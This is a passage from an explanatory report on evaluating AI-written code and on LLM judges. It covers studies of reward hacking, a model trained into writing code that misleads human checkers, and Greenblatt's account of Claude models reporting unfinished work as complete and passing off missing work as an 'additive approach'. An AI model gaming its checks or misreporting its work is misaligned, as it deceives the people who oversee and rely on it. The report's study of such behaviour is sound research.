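Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged programs that a small model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Programs that were correct | Hardly any |
| Programs that students approved | Up 14.3 percentage points |
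| Verdicts that were wrong | From 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students accepted | Up 18.3 percentage points |

The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier mix of problems can't explain its result. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote. The code had also become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

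By design, the reward missed much the same errors as the students. A program that worked for small inputs but failed for large ones could earn the full reward and also pass a quick human check. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward misses the errors that people miss, but it's weaker evidence about ordinary training on human feedback, because no person graded the programs during training.

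Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain many of its results. In the experiments where a model answered questions about long stories, they found that the training code had shortened the stories so much that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such examples can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

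The critics repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and corrected code. This time, training seemed to make the answers much more accurate, and there was no sign that the model had learned to mislead. Wen has defended the original set-up as realistic.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues also list problems with the programming experiment, but they didn't repeat it. The programming figures therefore still depend on ten students, one small model and a disputed set-up. Chandna and colleagues question whether this study demonstrated that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they don't question the general claim.

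People who keep working with the code may be better judges than people who have ten minutes. The Qwen Team trained models on the reactions of senior engineers at its company to a coding assistant, using another model to label each of the engineers' replies. Excluding initial requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. The team reports that training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. Engineers who return to the code for days may find faults that a quick test would miss, but they won't complain about faults they don't notice.

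### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that training of this kind has already affected widely used models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large tasks that were hard to check, they often left out difficult parts, reported that the work was complete and played down its problems. He suspects that the main cause is poor grading of such tasks during training.

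This is one expert's observation. Greenblatt gives examples but no systematic count, and he says his use of models is unusual because he often gives them very difficult tasks and lets them work unsupervised for a long time. He expects the problems to be less common in ordinary programming with frequent human input.

Ronny Fernandez explains in a comment on the post that training can favour good work over work that merely looks good only if the grader can tell them apart. If it can't, both earn the same reward, and making something look good is usually easier. The resulting model can still do well on tasks that are easy to check, because on those tasks work has to be good to look good.

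One of Greenblatt's examples shows how passing tests can hide unfinished work. He asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could do other things while waiting for a result. The model added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility, which made the missing work sound like a deliberate choice.

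Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They assessed simpler work reasonably well, but a misleading write-up sometimes convinced them that a failed project had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. A run in which the model cheated could look better to a reviewer than one that had achieved more.

Greenblatt noticed that reviewers seemed to do somewhat worse when a project had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on next. Those reviews didn't train the model, but they influenced which work it continued. Repeatedly selecting work by its reviews may therefore make the reviews less reliable even without training, much as picking the highest-scored page favours longer code in the invented example. He estimated that specially adapted instructions and reviews solved about 80% of one problem and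 50% of another.

In a reply to Greenblatt's post, an employee of an AI company accepts much of the description but finds the behaviour less worrying than other forms of misalignment. The employee thinks the models have picked up bad habits and aren't following a strategy to deceive people, which makes the problem easier to detect, and that for now it mainly makes the models less useful for some tasks. Greenblatt doesn't see the behaviour as deliberate sabotage either.

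Other replies suggest that part of the problem is a lack of ability. A model can work toward the right goal, make a mistake, fail to find it and report success. Wei Dai, a commenter, argues that such mistakes could be the more serious problem because they're harder to notice. Greenblatt places current models somewhere between a lack of ability and effort directed at the wrong goal.

One way to separate the two is to ask a model directly about its work. Greenblatt once asked a model to show him part of a dataset whose questions contained information the answerer was supposed to work out. It showed him a tidy sample and didn't mention the flaw. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it identified the flaw immediately, so it was at least able to recognise it.

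But the question was also a hint. Another commenter, who runs a software security company, reports that models searching for faults tend to list harmless features of the code when they can't find a real problem. A better test would be to show reviewers the same work with and without the model's summary. If they accepted bad work more often with the summary, that would be evidence that persuasive writing was misleading them, and not just the difficulty of the task.

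Newer models may already behave better. A commenter who tried Opus 4.7 soon after its release found that it was less likely to complete only part of a task. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks similarly demanding for the models of that time. He expects similar problems to last longer on tasks where experts often disagree about quality and a program can't determine it.

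### The pelican test

Developers can also train a model to do well on a public test. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) introduced a test by asking 16 models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose this request because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed for models to learn from. The test has since become famous, so such files are more likely to exist now, and a lab could attract attention with an especially good pelican.

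In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argues that a lab that trained a model to draw them would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles. If those drawings were much worse, he would know that the lab had trained for the pelican. He also notes that even the best models at the time still drew laughable pelicans.

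Castillo (2026) ran this check on a larger scale in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth among the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd among the 48 combinations.

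These rankings don't rule out special training, because a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat. Castillo therefore also looked for models that did unusually well on the famous request. Suppose a model usually scores 0.3 points above the average of the seven models. If it scores 1.0 point above the average on pelicans riding bicycles, and its other pelicans and bicycles don't explain the difference, it has an unexplained advantage of 0.7 points. These were his results:

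| Kind of advantage | Estimates for the seven models | Strongest evidence of an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | −0.11 to +0.14 points | None close to significant |
| Any animal on a bicycle | −0.18 to +0.27 points | Gemini 3.5 Flash, p = 0.022 |
| A pelican on a bicycle, beyond the other two | At most +0.35 points | GLM-5.2, p = 0.12 |

Castillo ran 21 of these comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one result with p below 0.05, and he found exactly one. He also checked whether the drawings looked memorised. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination that faced right in all 21 drawings, but pelicans on scooters faced right in 20 of 21 and herons on bicycles in 19 of 21.

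In his response to the check (2026), Willison called it excellent and far more careful than his own spot checks. The check makes a large, obvious advantage for one lab unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points.

The comparison also measures each model against the average of all seven. If every lab had trained on the pelican to a similar extent, the average would have risen too, and no model would have stood out, even with more drawings. Only the low overall ranking counts against that possibility, and that ranking also depends on how hard a pelican on a bicycle is to draw without special training.

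The choice of judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, makes Castillo's result less certain. Chi and colleagues suspected that this model can't use images properly when it compares web pages. Its ratings of Castillo's drawings clearly reflected something in the images, since it gave a vehicle rating of 1 or 2 to 20% of the planes but to no boats, scooters or skateboards. But Castillo didn't check how consistently it rated the same drawing, and inconsistent ratings could hide a small advantage.

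Labs may also train more broadly, on SVG in general or on animals riding vehicles. That would improve all 48 combinations together, and Castillo acknowledges that his experiment couldn't detect it. He notes that Google DeepMind openly works on SVG drawing. Such training is useful to people who want drawings, and a better pelican may then be a fair sign that a model draws better. But it makes the test a weaker sign of how a model handles an unfamiliar problem.

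A tester could learn more about how far the training carries over by changing the form of the request, such as asking for three pelicans beside a bicycle, or for a bicycle with no rider. A model with a general ability to draw should manage these too, but a model that had learned only to put one animal on one vehicle would do worse. As with the animals, the tester would have to allow for some requests being harder than others.

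### Renewing the judge

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed judge used in training can remain effective as models become more capable. A judge guides the model at first, but eventually the model learns to exploit the judge's gaps or does so well that the scores stop being informative. A better judge restores useful guidance until the same thing happens again.

The paper's most detailed evidence comes from ordinary programming tasks, for which the reward was passing a set of tests. The Qwen Team added a monitor that examined the record of each attempt and lowered the reward for shortcuts, such as looking up the published solution. During training, a model acting as a reviewer searched recent attempts for new tricks, and the Qwen Team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

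| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a listed shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a listed shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The first row suggests that the model trained without the monitor was the worse programmer, but anyone who looked only at the last row would have chosen it because it passed the tests more often. Late in training, its rate of passing without shortcuts fell sharply, even though it could still pass many tests.

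These results support monitoring, but they don't show that the monitor needed regular updates. To show that, the Qwen Team would have to compare it with a monitor whose list of shortcuts stayed the same. The results also depend on the monitor's verdicts. A model trained to avoid the listed shortcuts might find others that the monitor can't recognise, and the monitor would count those attempts as honest passes. A separate review of a sample of passing attempts would help show whether this happened.

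The paper also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a particular way. This rules out a perfect judge of all software, but it doesn't prevent an exact check of a narrower task. For example, a program can check that a circle is to the left of a rectangle in a simple SVG file, and that check won't become less accurate as models improve. A model could still pass this check with an ugly drawing, so the claim is more plausible for judges of overall quality.

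A long experiment could test whether such judges need constant renewal. Researchers would use one unchanged judge to train a series of increasingly capable models, and people would regularly grade samples of the models' output without seeing the judge's scores. The graders would need enough time to use the applications properly, since quick approval can reward hidden faults. If the judge's scores and the human grades kept rising together, that would be evidence against the need for constant renewal. The Qwen Team's interactive judge is a candidate because code length stayed stable in its training run, though stable length rules out only one form of reward hacking.

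## How much a noisy score can support

A judge makes mistakes even if no model has learned to exploit it, and those mistakes distort every score based on its verdicts. Pass rates come out too high or too low, and differences between models shrink. An evaluator who knows how often the judge is wrong can calculate a partial correction.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of working functions it passes, and its specificity is the share of broken functions it fails. The best judge in Chi and colleagues' test on games had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 71.1%.

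If a model writes 1,000 functions and 650 of them work, this judge will pass about 599 of the working functions and 101 of the 350 broken ones. That makes 700, so the model appears to succeed 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. In general:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

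For an observed 70%, that is 0.411 / 0.632, or about 65%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here is how the judge would distort other pass rates:

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41.5% |
| 50% | 60.5% |
| 65% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 79.5% |
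| 95% | 88.9% |

Weak models look much better than they are because they write more broken functions for the judge to approve by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out at one true rate, which is about 79% for this judge. Models above that rate look worse than they are. The judge's errors also shrink gaps between models to 63% of their real size, so a 10-point lead looks like 6.3 points.

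The correction makes the result less precise. Chi and colleagues' two percentages come from only 89 working and 323 broken requirements. By the formula Lee and colleagues use for the margin of error, these small samples alone add about 6 points of uncertainty in each direction, however many functions the judge grades. With 1,000 graded functions, the corrected rate would be 65% plus or minus 8 points. The uncorrected rate would be 70% plus or minus 3 points, a narrower range that excludes the true value. The real uncertainty is probably larger because many of the requirements came from the same games.

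The calculation also leaves out the judge's "unverifiable" verdicts. It counts every broken requirement the judge failed to identify (28.9% of them) as an approval. If half of those were "unverifiable" verdicts and an evaluator counted them as failures, the specificity would be about 86%, and the correction would raise an observed 70% to a true rate of about 72% instead of lowering it to 65%.

### When the judge errs more on some models

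The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. Suppose two models both succeed 65% of the time, but one makes faults that are harder to see, so the judge catches 60% of them instead of 71.1%. That model's observed success rate would be 73.9%, and the other's would be 70.0%. Applying the same correction to both would increase this false lead from 3.9 points to 6.1. A shared correction enlarges real and false differences alike and can never change the order of the models.

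Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case using real models. Two judges graded answers by the small models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' verdicts gave these estimates of its lead:

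| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 points (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 points (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The first two methods picked the wrong model, and their 95% intervals excluded a tie. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so a separate correction for Gemma produced an interval too wide to be useful.

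Fiedler therefore recommends reporting this number for each model, along with an interval for the difference between models. If the interval excludes zero, evaluators shouldn't use the same correction for both models. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe. In mathematics, both intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally good, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

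Unequal error rates are probably common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own family. One reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. For drawings, Liang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger generator had won or lost.

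### Using a small sample labelled by people

The safest way to learn how a judge errs on a particular model is to have people label some of that model's outputs. But those labels can also be used to estimate the pass rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a judge makes the estimate less uncertain, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. With their correction, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time to help. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

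They then tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbot answers. None was good enough to beat using human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. A judge that falls short may still be worth using if one set of labels can serve for many models, but that depends on the assumption of equal error rates that Fiedler warns about.

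Prediction-powered inference is a different way to combine the two sources. It starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

For example, people might label 200 outputs and accept 62% of them, while the judge accepts 68% of the same 200 and 70% of 10,000 others. The sample seems slightly harder than usual, so the estimate should be higher than 62%. In the original method, λ is 1, so the estimate rises by the full two-point difference between the judge's acceptance rates, to 64%.

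A refined version, PPI++, sets λ to minimize the uncertainty. For a judge as good as Chi and colleagues', λ would be about 0.68 and the estimate would be 63.4%. The margin of error would be about 5.0 points, down from 6.6 with the human labels alone. Getting the same margin from human labels alone would take about 350 of them. With a judge that does no better than guessing, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

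This method requires a labelled sample that resembles the outputs being evaluated. Chi and colleagues' 412 requirements would be a poor choice because only 22% of them worked, while the judge would have passed about 43%. With λ at 1, subtracting this 21-point difference would reduce an observed 70% to 49%. The earlier correction would still give 65% because it uses the judge's error rates on working and broken functions separately. As Lee and colleagues point out, this correction assumes that those error rates stay the same but allows the share of working functions to change.

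PPI++ did better than the other methods in Fiedler's biology test and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Doubling the number of human labels hardly changed the result. Fiedler blames the error on the judges' poor quality. An unrepresentative labelled sample could also be responsible, because the estimate depends mostly on the labels when the judges are this poor.

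With only a few dozen labels, the judge's error rates are themselves uncertain. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, deal with this by setting bounds on those rates. Their method jointly estimates how often the model fails, how often the judge catches a failure, and how often the judge flags a good output by mistake. It chooses the combination that makes all the human and judge labels most probable, considering only judge error rates within the bounds.

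An evaluator can take the bounds from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the labelled sample. If people find 20 failures and the judge catches 14 of them, their method allows a catch rate between about 57% and 79%. If the judge catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 66% to 73%.

These are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the true error rate and bias the estimate. In return, they prevent a few unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate of the judge's accuracy. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that sets separate bounds according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. After taking square roots, these are reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the typical error. The gains were largest when human labels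 were scarce.

### Mistakes in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If some labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will seem to make errors.

If the labels for a set of pairwise comparisons are right 85% of the time, a perfect judge will agree with them on 85% of the pairs. A judge that is also right 85% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels, will agree with them on 74.5%, because both are right on 72.25% of the pairs (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15). Treating this agreement rate as accuracy underrates the judge by 10.5 percentage points.

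The earlier correction formula reverses this calculation. With sensitivity and specificity both set to 85%, it converts an agreement rate of 74.5% back into an accuracy of 85%. But this works only if the errors are independent. If the judge and the annotators always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every pair and both would still be wrong 15% of the time. Shared mistakes are a real risk with generated code, because people and models can both trust code that looks convincing.

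A score can match majority-vote labels more often than individual annotators do, because a majority is more reliable than a single vote. In Liang and colleagues' test of real drawings, where each label was usually the majority of three votes, annotators matched the label 87.5% of the time on average and SVGFaith-Score matched it 88.0% of the time, but the score may still have room to improve. If the annotators made independent errors and there were no ties, a rate of 87.5% would mean that each annotator was right about 85% of the time and the majority about 94% of the time. A perfect score would then match about 94% of the labels. The true ceiling is probably lower, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs.

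For single votes by users, the ceiling could be much lower, given how often experts disagreed with them.

Wrong labels can also cause a correction to make a score less accurate. Suppose an evaluator tests a perfect judge on equal numbers of working and broken outputs, and 15% of the human labels are wrong. The judge's sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 85%. If the judge then correctly found that 70% of a model's outputs worked, the correction formula would raise this to 79%.

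### Ranking models with a poor judge

A judge that often picks the wrong page can still rank models correctly because random mistakes average out over many comparisons. If model A deserves to win 60% of its comparisons with model B, and the judge is right 60% of the time, A will receive 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the verdicts. A is still ahead, but it takes many comparisons to tell this small lead from chance. The last column shows how many it takes for the expected result to be two standard errors above 50%:

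| How often the judge is right | A's observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | About 100 |
| 80% | 56% | About 270 |
| 70% | 54% | About 620 |
| 60% | 52% | About 2,500 |
| 55% | 51% | About 10,000 |

Even with this many comparisons, about half of all experiments would fall short of two standard errors by chance. Reaching two standard errors 80% of the time would require about twice as many comparisons.

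Averaging doesn't help if the judge favours one of the models. If A's page is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge is right 57% of the time when A's is better and 63% of the time when B's is, the judge is right about 60% of the time overall. But A's observed win rate is only 49%, so B appears to be ahead, and more comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain.

A judge that is equally lenient with every model does less harm. *BenGER (2026)*, a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, found that lenient judges scored model-written solutions 6 to 18 points higher than human reviewers did. Their leniency changed how many solutions passed a fixed mark but not the ranking of the systems, and subtracting each judge's average excess largely restored the pass rates.

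The Qwen Team's results for web pages show how far rankings and single verdicts can diverge. In *The Verification Horizon*, two model judges scored pages that eight models had written for 671 tasks. They read the code, looked at screenshots and graded each page on a checklist with about 26 items on average. The paper compares both the models' ranking and the individual verdicts with people's:

| Judge and instructions | Rank correlation with people | Model pairs in the opposite order (out of 28) | Agreement on single comparisons |
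|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 4 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 4 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 3 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 3 | 36.1% |

(The third column follows from another rank correlation in the paper, Kendall's tau, if no models were tied.)

The judge with the better ranking agreed with people less often on single comparisons. But the rankings differ by only one pair of models, so eight models are too few to show which judge ranks better.

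Agreement of 34% to 41% would be worse than guessing if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably explain much of the low agreement. The paper's table doesn't show how ties were counted. If people called half of the pairs ties and the judge never did, 40.4% overall would mean the judge agreed with people on about 81% of the other pairs. If there were few ties, the judge would pick the worse page more often than the better one, which would be hard to reconcile with its good rankings.

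Eight models form 28 pairs, so 671 tasks should produce 18,788 comparisons, but the percentages are based on 15,698. If the researchers removed the other 3,090 because they were ties, ties would be a less likely explanation for the low agreement. Failed pages or missing human labels could also account for the gap. Until the reason is known, the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate the judge is on a single pair.

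### Consistent judges can still be wrong

The two Qwen judges also show why agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. Their rankings differed from each other on only one pair of models, but each differed from people's ranking on three or four. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found a similar pattern in single scores, with judges agreeing with one another more than with the labels on all seven datasets with graded scores. Longer reasoning changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a point.

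Other tests compare a judge's verdicts with each other, which requires no human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called SAGE. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six written answers in all 15 possible pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. SAGE measures how often the verdict fails to reverse when the answers change places. It also counts how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, no single ranking fits the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

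The easier part of SAGE uses answers from six models of different strength, while the harder part uses six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. A judge that contradicts itself on 25% of pairs gives a wrong verdict at least 12.5% of the time, because at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong.

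A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect result on SAGE unless two answers were equally long. Across 13 models, consistency on SAGE had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with accuracy on two benchmarks with human labels. This suggests that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but it doesn't show that a consistent judge is accurate on a particular kind of task, such as drawings.

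People also did badly on SAGE, giving inconsistent verdicts for 33% of the pairs on complex tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable standard. But when two answers are almost equally good, a person may change their mind without making a serious mistake.

A judge's scores can also conflict with its choices when it compares two answers directly. In Wang, Song and colleagues' *TrustJudge* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its own pairwise choices for 23.3% of pairs. In some of these conflicts, the model had given both answers the same score on a five-point scale but then picked a winner. Using a finer scale and the probabilities the model assigned to each score reduced the rate to 14.9%.

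*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately. Nine people and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

| Judge | All three scores identical | Correlation with people | Average score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points higher |
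| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points higher |

The people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, so current judges may do much better. The results still show that asking the same judge a question repeatedly is a poor test of its accuracy. Subtracting 23 points from Llama's scores would correct their average but leave the correlation at 0.275.
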